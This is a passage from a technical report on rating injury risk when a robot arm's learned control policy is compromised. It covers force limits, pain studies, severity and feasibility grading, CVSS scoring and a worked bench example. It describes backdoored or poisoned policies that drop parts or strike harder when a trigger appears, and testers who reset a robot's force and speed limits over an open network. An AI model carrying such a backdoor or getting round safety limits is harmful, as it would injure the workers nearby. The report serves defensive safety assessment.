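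The 949 N figure is still only a rough estimate. It implies that the arm squeezes the hand by 13 mm, and real tissue doesn't behave like a simple spring under that much compression. The formula also leaves out the motors, which may keep pushing after the impact.

Slowing the arm may not be enough to protect a trapped hand. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of the new ISO 10218-2 had a reduced-speed mode that treated any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. At that speed, the calculated force on the trapped hand is 237 N, well above the 140 N limit for lasting contact.

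### How heavy the arm really is

Researchers disagree about whether the model is too strict. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the model's speed limit "severely conservative", partly because the model uses half the moving mass, which is often more than a person would feel in a collision. The paper also objects that the specification assumes a collision with no rebound. Zanella and colleagues answer the second objection by pointing out that the force peaks before any rebound begins, so the rebound doesn't affect the result.

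Zanella and colleagues agree that the estimate of the robot's mass is often too high, but warn that it is too low in some poses. The effective mass depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. An arm stretched almost straight can't fold easily when it hits something head-on, so it behaves like a heavier object. Kirschner and colleagues report that the specification says to avoid contact near such poses.

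If the bench arm's effective mass were 20 kg in its worst pose instead of 12 kg, the force on the chest would rise from 480 to 577 N, and the force on the trapped hand from 949 to 1,225 N. The force on the free hand would barely change, at 209 N. A robot doing its normal work may seldom use its worst pose near a person, but an attacker could train the policy to use it.

### What the 2025 standard requires

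The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 keeps the limits unchanged. Hartmann and colleagues report that the limits now appear in Annex M, which is non-binding guidance, although the main text refers to it. The final draft also kept using half the robot's mass as the mass in contact. Contact with the head or face needs a separate assessment under the new edition.

Clause 6.3.3 now requires the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a workplace, to measure the forces and pressures of contact, not just calculate them. Annex N describes a method in which the robot strikes a device whose spring and padding imitate a body part. The annex also covers calibration and how to measure the worst case. The handbook supplied with the robot must also state the effective masses, contact areas and limits.

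Measurement helps because the data needed for a calculation may be hard to get. Kirschner and colleagues studied four commercial robots and found reliable manufacturer's data on joint mass for only one.

An integrator would normally measure where the intended task could bring the robot into contact with someone, but a compromised policy can take the arm elsewhere. The assessor should therefore ask for measurements at the highest speed the safety functions allow, in the poses in which the arm would hit hardest, and at every fixed surface against which it could trap someone.

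### When the contact is narrow

Suppose the bench arm hits the same free hand with the edge of a metal part, 1 mm wide and touching the skin along 4 cm, so the contact area is 0.4 cm². The force is still 207 N, which is within the force limit, but the average pressure is about 520 N/cm². This exceeds the transient limit for the back of the non-dominant hand, which is 380 N/cm², twice the quasi-static limit of 190 N/cm².

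To find a safe speed, the assessor first multiplies the pressure limit by the area. This gives a permitted force of 152 N, so the arm would have to slow to 0.73 m/s. For the breastbone, where the transient limit is 240 N/cm², the permitted force is 96 N and the permitted speed is 0.20 m/s. Even these speeds may be too high, because pressure is rarely even along an edge.

Zanella and colleagues suggest using the same calculation in reverse, so that doubling the contact area would allow double the speed. An assessor should be careful with this, because a large, soft surface may keep the pressure low while the blow still exceeds the separate force limit.

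The force at which a blow becomes painful depends on the shape of the object. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, swung a 13 kg pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 male volunteers. They estimated that three quarters of the men would feel pain in the upper arm by 272 N with a wide cylinder and by 168 N with a narrow wedge. The specification allows 300 N on the upper arm for any shape, so an assessor who checks only force could accept a blow that most people would find painful.

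### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers slowly pressed a small probe against 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) describes a Korean study that repeated part of the Mainz work. The force limits have a weaker basis. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes them as preliminary estimates from earlier literature and reports new tests intended to replace them.

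| Study | Volunteers | Body sites | Type of test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 90 men aged 20–50 | 15 | Slow pressing | Pain began at mean pressures of 65 to 196 N/cm² |
| Han and colleagues (2022) | 40 men aged 20–29 | 29 | Slow pressing | Pain began at mean forces of 24 to 107 N and became unbearable at 90 to 430 N |
| Behrens and colleagues | 112 men and women of working age | 28 | Slow pressing and pendulum impacts | Proposed limits of 70 to 390 N for blunt impacts |
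| Han and colleagues (2024) | 37 men aged 19–32 | 2 | Pendulum impacts | Pain began at lower forces with a narrow wedge |

In the slow tests, a machine or a hand crank pushed the probe forward until the volunteer felt the pressure turn into pain. In the impact tests, the researchers swung the pendulum a little faster each time until the volunteer reported pain.

The specification's pressure limits are the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the limit. The 2022 Korean results suggest that the force limits protect even less against pain. At 28 of the 29 sites, at least three quarters of the men felt pain before the force reached the ISO limit. At the breastbone, three quarters felt pain by 50 N, where the limit is 140 N.

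### Why pain and not injury

Park and colleagues give two reasons for basing limits on pain. Researchers have no accurate data on the forces that cause mild injuries, and injuring volunteers to get them would be unethical. Pain also starts before injury, so a robot that causes no pain should cause no injury.

Critics think this makes robots needlessly slow. Behrens and colleagues note that in early studies, bruising or swelling began at about three times the load that caused pain. They call for a debate about allowing slightly higher loads. Han and colleagues go further in their 2022 study and suggest setting the limit at the most pain a person can bear. Some of their volunteers had red skin or minor bruises at that level, but none needed treatment.

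That is reassuring for young, healthy men who could stop the test at any moment, but it is little evidence of what would happen to a 60-year-old worker whose hand a robot has trapped. The higher limit would also leave a smaller margin for error if an altered policy made the robot use a sharper object or hit a more sensitive body part than the assessor expected.

Researchers also dispute the measurements themselves. Behrens and colleagues tested a control group with the type of probe the Mainz team used and got much lower values. For the abdomen, the pressure by which 90% of people would feel pain was 49 N/cm² in the control group and 335 N/cm² in the Mainz data. The Mainz team also reported a force threshold of only 36 N for the abdomen, which is hard to reconcile with such a high pressure. The control group had only eleven people, but Park and colleagues' results are closer to that group's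 values than to the Mainz values. An assessor should therefore be wary of the pressure limits for soft parts of the body.

Pain sensitivity also varies greatly between people. When Behrens and colleagues slowly pressed a blunt probe against the forehead, pain began at an average of 77 N, with a standard deviation of 58 N. In Park and colleagues' study, volunteers under 30 were more sensitive than older ones at every site, by up to a third.

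The main difficulty in estimating severity is that a pain limit doesn't show how bad an injury would be above it. The 480 N blow to the chest is 1.7 times the ISO limit, but more than four times the 110 N that Behrens and colleagues propose for the breastbone. If bruising begins at about three times the pain threshold, a bruise is likely. It is less clear whether 949 N would break a bone in the hand. Zanella and colleagues explain that data on serious injuries come mostly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. Until better data exist, the assessor should treat a fracture as possible.

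### What the model leaves out

The model covers blunt contact between a robot and a healthy adult, so the assessor needs another way to grade everything else. A scale with four grades is enough:

1. The injury heals without treatment.
2. The person needs treatment but should recover fully.
3. The injury is permanent, such as a lost finger or blindness in one eye.
4. The injury is life-threatening or fatal.

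The assessor records the worst injury that is reasonably possible. If it's unclear from the evidence which of two grades applies, the higher one is safer.

| Harm or person | What to find out | Possible worst grade |
|---|---|---|
| Blade or point | How deep it can go, and what lies under the skin there | 4 |
| Hot part or liquid | Temperature, area of skin and time in contact | 3, or 4 for a large scald |
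| Chemical | Strength, amount, and whether someone could swallow it | 4 |
| Falling load | Mass, height, shape, and who could be underneath | 3 for a foot, 4 for a head |
| Eye | Any object that could reach it | 3, or 4 for a long point |
| Child | Size, and which body parts are at the height of the arm | 4 |
| Patient | Wounds, fragile bones, loss of feeling, attached tubes | 4 |

Force limits are almost meaningless for a blade. A knife edge 0.01 mm wide pressing along 1 cm of skin has a contact area of 0.001 cm², so a force of 1 N, roughly the weight of a small apple, produces a pressure of 1,000 N/cm². Kirschner and colleagues explain that the injury also depends on whether the person can move away. A sharp object that would otherwise cut a hand may stab it if the hand is trapped.

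A falling part can hit harder than the arm that dropped it. The 2 kg part reaches 4.2 m/s if it falls 0.9 m, and has about 18 J of kinetic energy. The specification has no values for the foot, but using the lower leg's mass of 75 kg and stiffness of 60 N/mm gives a force of about 1,400 N, compared with the lower leg's transient limit of 260 N. This force is high enough to treat a broken toe as likely in ordinary shoes, and a permanent injury as possible if a sharp edge lands first.

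Estimating how severe a burn could be requires the contact time as well as the temperature, because a worker who can let go of a hot part is exposed for less time than one whose hand is trapped beneath it. The 2025 standard refers to ISO 13732, which covers hot and cold surfaces. For chemicals, the supplier's safety data sheet is a better starting point than any robot standard.

There is least data on some of the places where a blow could do most harm. The 29 sites include the forehead, temple, jaw muscle and neck, but not the eye. Doctors advised Behrens and colleagues not to test the neck because a blow could damage important nerves. Their proposed neck limit is the temple limit multiplied by 1.2. Han and colleagues left hands out of their 2024 impact tests because of the risk of fractures.

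None of these studies tested children, and the researchers excluded people with various illnesses. Reducing an adult limit in proportion to a child's weight would be guesswork because, for example, a child's head may be at the height of an adult's hip. A clinician should set the grade for patients, as with the force limits.

### Rate the worst contact an attacker could cause

An assessor normally rates the contacts that are foreseeable in normal use or ordinary misuse. At the bench, the obvious one is a bump to the worker's hand during a handover. This choice is reasonable if collisions are accidental, because the hand is the body part nearest the gripper for most of the shift.

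An attacker can choose the trigger and the object, so the assessor should also rate the worst combination of body part, object and moment possible within the robot's reach.

| | Foreseeable contact | Worst reachable contact |
|---|---|---|
| Body part | Hand | Face |
| Object | Smooth finished part | Unfinished part with a sharp edge |
| Moment | Hand in mid-air at the handover | Worker leaning over, with their head against the bench |
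| Calculated force at 1.0 m/s | 207 N | 949 N |
| Grade | 1 | 4 |

The force in the last column is the same as for the trapped hand because the specification gives the face and the hand the same stiffness. The limit for the face is less than half the limit for the hand, and the sharp edge makes the injury worse than you would expect from the force alone.

"Reachable" limits the assessment to injuries that could physically happen. The arm can't use a knife that is locked in another room. Facial injuries can be excluded if a fixed barrier keeps the worker's head out of the space above the bench, but not just because the worker usually stands back.

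Most robots could get a grade 4 somewhere, particularly in a home with a kitchen knife and a small child, and that grade alone wouldn't be enough to decide what to fix first. Recording both grades, with an empty gripper and with an object in it, helps. If a robot goes from grade 1 to grade 4 when someone leaves a blade within reach, its owner can fix that specific problem, but a robot that is grade 4 with an empty gripper may need a different arm.

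Published attacks don't show the precision needed to hit a face at the right moment. That makes such an injury less likely but no milder, so the assessor should leave the severity grade as it is.

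## Estimate the likelihood when someone intends the harm

Machine safety assessors have an established method for estimating how likely an injury is, but it assumes that nobody is trying to cause one. For a compromised policy, an assessor can keep part of this method but has to replace the rest.

### How machine safety estimates likelihood

ISO 12100 splits the likelihood of an injury into three factors, which Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Machine Safety*. Exposure is how often people are where the hazard could reach them. Occurrence is the chance that the dangerous event happens. Avoidance is the chance that someone can still escape or limit the injury. The assessor grades each factor and the severity of the injury, then uses a decision tree called a risk graph to find a risk index from 1 to 6.

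The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 still applies. DIN, the German standards body, lists new subclauses on cybersecurity in the planned revision. The second draft of that revision failed its vote in October 2025. A third draft went out for comment in August 2026, according to IBF Solutions, which sells software for machine safety assessments.

A similar graph shows how reliable a safety function has to be. According to IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of Germany's accident insurers, the required reliability depends on whether the injury would normally heal, whether anyone reaches into the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spends more than a twentieth of the operating time there, and whether they could get out of the way.

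At the bench, the worst injury is permanent or fatal, the worker reaches in every 30 seconds, and the arm moves too fast to dodge. On the graph, those answers lead to PL e, the strictest level. The result would be PL c if the assessor considered only a bump to a free hand, an injury that heals.

The assessor may then lower the result by one level if the dangerous event is unlikely. IFA gives reliability data and the accident history of comparable machines as evidence for this. Neither covers attacks, so the assessor should not use them to justify the lower level when assessing the risk of tampering. For the robot's own safety functions, though, ISO 10218 takes precedence over the general standards and requires only PL d.

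### What the levels measure

Each performance level corresponds to a range of failure rates. Engineers can also use safety integrity levels (SIL), a scale from another standard, IEC 62061. Lundteigen gives the ranges, and Hartmann and colleagues give the requirements for robots. Robots within the standard's limits on mass, force and speed are Class I, and all others are Class II.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Integrity level | Required by ISO 10218-1:2025 for |
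|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | – |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | Class I robots |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | – |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | Class II robots, including the bench arm |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | – |

The 2011 edition required PL d for every robot, so the new one is more lenient towards small, slow arms.

A dangerous failure means the safety function would not work if needed. It doesn't hurt anyone unless something else goes wrong too. At 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, a robot that runs 4,000 hours a year would have one about every 250 years. The rate covers the whole safety function, from the sensor to the part that stops the arm, but not the policy, which has no performance level.

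### Why a failure rate does not describe a backdoor

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and then it may act every time, whereas a worn relay is about as likely to fail when the bench is empty as when a hand is in the way. Suppose a trigger is present for one afternoon a year and the arm drops 20 parts that afternoon. Averaged over 4,000 operating hours a year, that is one dropped part every 200 hours, which understates the rate that afternoon and overstates it for the rest of the year.

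The attacker's choice of trigger also changes the exposure. If the worker's hand is within reach for 3 of every 30 seconds, a random fault has a one in ten chance of occurring while the hand is there, whereas a backdoor that acts only during the handover always does. The difference is larger for a technician who enters the danger zone for ten minutes a month. The 15-minute rule puts this exposure in the lowest grade, but a trigger that appears only during maintenance would concentrate the danger in those ten minutes. The assessor should therefore grade exposure at the worst moment an attacker could choose.

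Intent changes the estimate most when a company has many robots. If 500 robots each run 4,000 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour gives up to two failures a year across all of them. The chance that two failures fall on the same day is about 1 in 365, so the company can normally repair one robot while the other 499 keep working. But an attacker who alters one update can change the policy on all 500 robots on the same day. They wouldn't all hurt someone that day, because the trigger and a person both have to be present, but the company could no longer treat them as 500 separate risks.

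Engineers do allow for common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once, but the calculation Lundteigen describes applies to the parts of a single safety function, not to a fleet. Butcher (2019), an inspector at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, warns in *Cyber Security* that an attack can cause an accident and also disable the protections against it. At the bench, this could happen if the same update channel delivers both the policy and the speed-limit settings.

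Failure rates still help estimate how often a protection would be missing when an attack comes. If a dangerous fault stays hidden until a yearly check, then at 10⁻⁶ failures per hour each safety function would be out of action for an average of 0.2% of its working time. On the day of the altered update, about one of the 500 robots would have no working speed limit.

### Rating how feasible an attack is

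One alternative is to estimate how hard an attack would be. The assessor considers what access, skill, time and equipment an attacker would need, and rates attacks that need less as more feasible. Britain's safety regulator uses a simple version for industrial sites. Purewal explains in *Cyber Security* that the regulator replaces likelihood with vulnerability, which depends on how exposed a system is and how difficult it would be to attack.

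EN 50742, a European standard for machines, is in its final vote. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* describes a table that combines the machine's exposure, the attacker's abilities and the time available into an "attack potential", which determines how much protection each safety function needs. The scale runs from SRSL0 for completely isolated networks to SRSL3 for the most serious threats. CENELEC, the standards body responsible, also wants EN 50742 to be compatible with the Common Criteria, an older scheme for evaluating the security of IT products (Stein and Sonnenburg, 2025, *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*).

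A feasibility rating has the advantage that assessors can check much of it, for example by trying to gain access themselves. Steger, Markis and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a security test at a model factory in Vienna. The testers cracked the wireless password and found every machine on one undivided network. Some of the robots obeyed commands from anyone on that network. The testers could restart a robot remotely after a safety stop and load new settings for its permitted forces and speeds. The factory had taken no security precautions, so the result doesn't show how easy an attack would be elsewhere.

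The ratings go out of date quickly, because an attack that needs an expert this year may need only a downloaded program next year. They can also miss backdoors introduced during training, so an arm on an isolated network might be rated SRSL0 while running a policy that someone trained on altered demonstrations. CENELEC's December 2025 draft, *Safety of machinery*, covers a machine's interfaces to external services but not the services themselves, so it presumably excludes a cloud server that trains the policy.

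### Using IEC 62443 security levels

IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, grades protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand. Level 1 is for accidental or casual misuse, and level 2 is for deliberate attacks with simple means. Level 3 is for attackers with specialist skills and moderate resources, and level 4 is for attackers with the same skills, large resources and strong motivation. The levels look like safety integrity levels (SILs) but have no failure rates attached, and a component can be rated SIL 2 and have no protection against an intruder.

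An engineer can turn a level into a list of controls. iTeh Standards' *Security for industrial automation and control systems* lists the groups of controls for components, including those that prevent unauthorised changes and restrict the flow of data. Buyers can therefore write a level into a contract.

Someone still has to choose the level, and that again requires estimating likelihood, because ISA, an automation engineers' society, describes risk in the IEC 62443 process as consequence multiplied by likelihood. The IEC 62443 controls also do little about a policy that was altered before it arrived. A related specification, IEC TS 63074, applies the series to a machine's safety-related controls, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. That helps protect the speed limit from tampering, but the policy isn't normally one of those safety-related controls.

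### Analysing safety and security together

Safety and security specialists often work separately and mean different things by risk. Gleirscher and colleagues write that safety engineers multiply the likelihood of a hazard by its severity, whereas security engineers start from threats and access, and include losses such as stolen designs. The two groups can do one analysis together, or work separately and exchange findings at agreed points. At the bench, a security specialist might know that a contractor can edit the training data, and a safety engineer might know that an early release could break a toe, but they need both facts to see the risk.

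Steger and colleagues propose a score that multiplies damage, rated from 0 to 4, by probability, rated from 1 to 5. This puts faults and attacks on one list, but the multiplication can mislead. An attack that could kill someone but seems extremely unlikely scores 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a minor nuisance with a probability of 4. The assessor also still has to rate the probability by judgement.

Another approach, described in the technical report IEC TR 63069, is to build a security perimeter and analyse safety inside it. Safety and security specialists can then keep their own methods, and the work takes less of their time than a joint analysis. But the safety analysis relies on the perimeter keeping attackers out, and a compromised policy can enter as an ordinary delivery.

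### Assuming the policy is compromised

The assessor can also skip likelihood and ask only what would happen if the policy were compromised. CENELEC's draft supports this approach, stating that nobody can predict the probability of a malicious attempt, so assessors can only judge the risk by its effect on functional safety. This approach keeps the assessor from overlooking a severe injury just because an attack seems far-fetched, and the conclusions don't change whenever someone publishes a new attack.

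The draft also states that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards". This is reasonable for a machine with a fixed program, but for a manipulation policy it holds only if the hazard list already includes everything within the robot's reach, because an altered policy can pick up a knife that the task never uses.

The main drawback of this approach is that it doesn't help an assessor decide what to fix first, because almost any robot arm that can pick up a knife could cause a life-threatening injury. A company that trains its own model under tight control would get the same result as one that downloads a model from a stranger, so the result would give it no reason to keep those controls.

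### The guesswork objection

Butcher's objection applies to all the methods that use likelihood. Safety engineers can predict failure rates from experience, but there is no comparable record of attacks. Attackers also adapt to defenses, so a route that looks unlikely may become attractive once the company has closed the others. A figure such as "2% a year" would be a guess that readers could mistake for a measurement.

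Estimating the chance of an attack involves guesswork, as does ordinary risk assessment. Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration using a Heuristics-based Approach*, point out that the scoring methods in ISO/TR 14121-2, the guide to applying ISO 12100, include subjective elements. But a wrong estimate of the chance of an attack may go uncorrected for years, whereas dropped parts will soon reveal that an engineer has underestimated how often a gripper fails.

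Katranis and colleagues try to replace some of the judgement with measurement. They score a scene by the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed and the direction the person is facing. In two recorded handovers, one safe and one dangerous, the speed scores were almost identical, but the person in the dangerous one stood close to the arm for longer. An assessor could use such recordings to find when a worker is most exposed, but not to tell whether anyone will attack. The researchers also chose by hand to give head direction twice the weight of the other measures.

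Assessors do better to separate the chance that someone tries to cause harm from the chance that they succeed. They can rarely know the motives behind an attempt, but the chance of success depends partly on facts they can check, such as who can edit the training data. CENELEC's draft implies the same distinction, since it rules out predicting attempts but includes an annex on threat assessment. An assessor can assume that someone will try, rate how hard it would be to succeed, and use the ratings to compare attack routes without turning them into probabilities.

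### Applying a feasibility rating to the bench

Suppose the company that owns the bench arm downloads a free pretrained model and adapts it with demonstrations its own staff recorded. It later installs updates from a supplier. Its robots are on a separate, protected part of the network. The table lists four attack routes, each graded from 1 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy). The scale is invented for this example, and the grades are judgements.

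| Route | Access | Skill | Time | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee alters the demonstrations | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A stranger publishes an altered model that the company downloads | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| An intruder on the factory network replaces the policy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| An intruder at the supplier alters an update | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

An attacker needs all four things, so the result for each route is the lowest grade in its row. The attacker needs only one route, so the robot's grade is the highest result, which is 2.

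If the company requires two people to approve every change to the demonstrations, the grade for an employee's access might fall from 3 to 1. The robot's grade would stay at 2 because of the downloaded model. To lower it to 1, the company would also have to get its model from a source it can check. The assessor should also record how many robots each route reaches. Altering an update is hard, but an attacker has more reason to try if the update reaches 500 robots.

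The grade takes the place of occurrence in the ISO 12100 method. Exposure is high for every harm the attacker can time, and avoidance depends on the physical facts. For example, a worker has little chance of moving a foot in the 0.43 s a part takes to fall. Occurrence also depends on whether an altered policy can produce the movement. Researchers have made arms drop objects when a trigger appears, so the dropped part keeps its 2. No published attack times a blow to a worker's face, so the assessor could give that a 1 and raise it if a new experiment demonstrates such a blow.

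## Rate the risk, and see what software severity scores leave out

The assessor has now graded each harm by how bad the injury could be, from 1 to 4, and how feasible the attack is, from 1 to 3. A risk matrix combines the two grades into a rating. Security teams more often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. The two methods can lead a company to fix different things on the same robot.

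### A risk matrix for the bench

Companies can draw up their own risk matrix. The one below is for the bench example only.

| Severity | Feasibility 1 (hard) | Feasibility 2 | Feasibility 3 (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: life-threatening or fatal | High | High | High |
| 3: permanent | Medium | High | High |
| 2: needs treatment | Low | Medium | High |
| 1: heals untreated | Low | Low | Medium |

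If a harm rates High, nobody works within the arm's reach until the company has reduced the risk. If it rates Medium, the company reduces the risk at the next planned stop. If it rates Low, the robot can keep working until something changes.

A life-threatening injury always rates High here, because the feasibility grade is a judgement and could be wrong.

The matrix leaves out exposure and avoidance because they hardly differ between the harms at the bench.

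| Harm | Severity | Feasibility | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp part pins the worker's face to the bench | 4 | 1 | High |
| Part falls on a foot | 3 | 2 | High |
| Worker grips an unfinished part with sharp edges | 2 | 2 | Medium |
| Arm bumps a hand in mid-air | 1 | 1 | Low |

The feasibility grade is the bench's overall 2, except for the face injury and the bump, which no published attack has demonstrated.

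Of the two harms rated High, the company should deal with the falling part first, since that attack is more feasible. One possible remedy that requires no software change is a shelf 10 cm below the arm's path, which would reduce the part's energy on landing from 18 J to 2 J. The part could still injure a hand resting on the shelf, so the severity would fall only to 2 and the rating to Medium.

### How CVSS scores a flaw

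FIRST, an American non-profit that supports computer security response teams, published the current specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, in 2023. The software's maker usually publishes a base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated High, and scores of 9.0 or above are rated Critical.

The base score combines ease of attack with impact. An attack is easier if it works over a network, needs no login, has no special defences to get around and needs no action from another person. Impact means loss of confidentiality (the attacker can read data), integrity (the attacker can change it) and availability (the system stops working).

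Version 3 calculates the score with a formula. For a flaw that affects only the system it is in, the formula is

ease of attack = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

- *AV* is the attack vector, from 0.85 for an attack over a network to 0.2 for one that requires touching the machine.
- *AC*, *PR* and *UI* stand for attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. Their values for the easiest attack are 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85.
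- *C*, *I* and *A* are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each 0, 0.22 or 0.56.

The score is the sum of the two results, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The formula has no term for injury, so a high loss of integrity adds the same amount whether the attacker can alter an invoice or the path of a robot arm. FIRST lists threats to life among the factors that CVSS leaves out and users have to consider separately.

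### The 2018 criticism

In *Towards an Open Standard for Assessing the Severity of Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2018), Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues argued that this makes CVSS unsuitable for robots. Most of them worked for Alias Robotics, a robot security company. One of their examples was a device that plugs into a car and connects a phone to the car's internal networks. An attacker could use a flaw in the device to crash the car, but the flaw scored only 7.6, or 8.8 if the assessor counted effects beyond the device.

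The proposed Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) adds a safety term to the impact formula. The term is 1.2 × *H*, where *H* is 0.35 if a person could get hurt, 0.15 if only the surroundings could be damaged, and 0 if there is no danger. The formula multiplies this term by 6.42, so a danger to people adds 6.42 × 0.42, or about 2.7 points. RVSS also gives more weight to old flaws and distinguishes robots in public places from those behind locked doors.

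Their example of a flaw in small Robotis robots, which are mostly toys and teaching aids, shows how the changes work together. Anyone who could reach the robot over its network could move its joints without logging in. CVSS 3.0 gives 3.89 for ease of attack and 5.18 for impact, or 9.1 after rounding up. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues then took into account that an attacker would need to be nearby and have physical access, which lowered the score to 6.4. The flaw's age raised it to 6.6, and possible damage to the surroundings raised it to 7.7. (The paper gives three different weights for age, and only 1.2 produces these scores.)

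The result is sensible for a toy, but most of the change came from the difficulty of the attack, not the new safety term. The result is less convincing for VGo, a telepresence robot that they considered to pose little danger, where a flaw rose from 8.8 to the maximum of 10. A flaw that could let an intruder turn off the safety mechanisms of a Universal Robots industrial arm also scored 10. Adding points for safety does little to separate dangerous robots from harmless ones when the scores are already near the top of the scale.

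Medical device makers have a similar problem. The FDA has approved a set of questions, dated September 2019, for applying CVSS 3.0 to medical devices in a way that considers the patient. MITRE developed the method and tested it with two makers of infusion pumps. In its approval, the FDA says to publish the score together with its vector string, a list of the values behind the score.

### What version 4.0 added

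CVSS 4.0, released in November 2023, has two ways to record a danger to people. A maker can fill in an optional supplemental safety metric, which never changes the score. A company that uses the product can instead add a safety value to its environmental metrics, which adapt the score to its own site, and this value can change the score.

Both use injury categories from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems. "Negligible" means minor injuries at worst, "marginal" means major injuries, "critical" means one death and "catastrophic" means several deaths. The environmental safety value applies when an injury rated marginal or worse is predictable.

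FIRST also changed the scoring method. It sorted about 15 million combinations of values into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups' severity, and assigned scores from the resulting order. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* describes the part of the method that covers effects on other systems. This part has three levels, and a flaw can reach the highest only if someone has entered the safety value.

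This answers part of the 2018 criticism. It makes sense for the user to enter the value, because a maker of robot arms can't know what each customer's arm will hold. But many people will see only the published base score. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, assesses base metrics but not environmental or supplemental ones.

The safety value is also coarse, since a crushed finger and an accident that kills several people get the same value. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* keeps all four categories separate, and an assessor could use it for the severity side of a risk matrix. It distinguishes one death from several, which is useful for a company with hundreds of robots. The grades used here are more helpful for one worker at a bench because they separate a permanent injury from one that heals after treatment.

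### The PolyScope flaw

Universal Robots' advisory *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs the company's arms. An attacker who can reach a network service called the Dashboard Server can run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. The attack works only if the service is on, and a firewall normally blocks access from the internet. When the company published the advisory in May, nobody had reported an attack using the flaw.

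The base score is 9.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. In the CVSS 3.1 formula above, the attack gets 3.89 for ease, the same as the one on the Robotis robots, and 5.87 for impact, because all three losses are high. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

Universal Robots doesn't mention injury in the advisory. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's notice, *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026), links to the full list of CVSS 4.0 values. The list records no effect on anything beyond the vulnerable system and gives no value for safety, so the published score is the same whether the arm packs foam or holds a blade.

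The owner of the arm with the blade could add the safety value, but this would raise the CVSS 4.0 score by at most 0.7 because the scale ends at 10. The owner of the arm that packs foam might have to add it too, since a large arm can crush a hand even with an empty gripper. Both owners could then assess their robots carefully and still get the same score. RVSS wouldn't help much either, because a flaw that scores 9.8 without the safety term can gain only 0.2.

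Both owners should install the update, so the missing information doesn't affect the most urgent decision. It matters more for a company that can't update all its robots at once and must choose which to stop first. It could also change the priority of a flaw with a middling score.

Owners should follow the advisory on which version to install. Universal Robots fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1, but the description in the CVE Program's *Command injection in Dashboard Server interface* (2026) gives 5.21.1. The same record lists every version before 5.25.1 as affected, so the lower number is probably a mistake.

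### Rating the bench with CVSS

Suppose the computer that runs the bench policy has a similar flaw that would let an intruder replace the policy. The CVSS 4.0 base score is again 9.3. The company's robots are on a separate, protected network. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* scores the same values at 8.7 if a firewall keeps outsiders away. An intrusion prevention system that recognises the attack would lower the score to 7.7, but the bench doesn't have one. The company then adds the safety value because a serious injury is predictable, which gives a score between 8.7 and 10.

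The table compares this score with the matrix rating for an object falling on a foot.

| Situation | Matrix rating | CVSS 4.0 score |
|---|---|---|
| Bench as described | High | 8.7 to 10 |
| Company fixes the software flaw | High | No flaw left to score |
| Company adds the shelf | Medium | 8.7 to 10 |
| Arm carries foam blocks instead of metal parts | Low | 8.7 to 10 |

A company that used only CVSS would install the fix and consider the problem solved, even though the two easiest attack routes, through the demonstrations and the downloaded model, would still be open. The risk from the falling part would therefore still be High.

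A backdoor in a downloaded policy may not involve a software flaw, in which case there is nothing to score with CVSS. Even if an assessor treats the backdoor itself as the flaw, the CVSS metrics fit poorly because they describe what an attacker does to break in, and a backdoor triggered by an ordinary object can act when no attacker is present.

A company that used only the matrix might add the shelf and leave the software flaw unfixed. An intruder could still stop the production line, steal data or replace the policy with one that causes a different injury. The company needs CVSS to decide which software to update first, and the matrix to decide whether people can work beside the arm. FIRST suggests handling flaws that affect human safety through a separate process, which could include asking for a new matrix rating.

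### How the risk differs from a purely digital compromise

A digital compromise can also injure people. For example, an altered chatbot could tell a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a drug. Each of the differences below therefore has exceptions.

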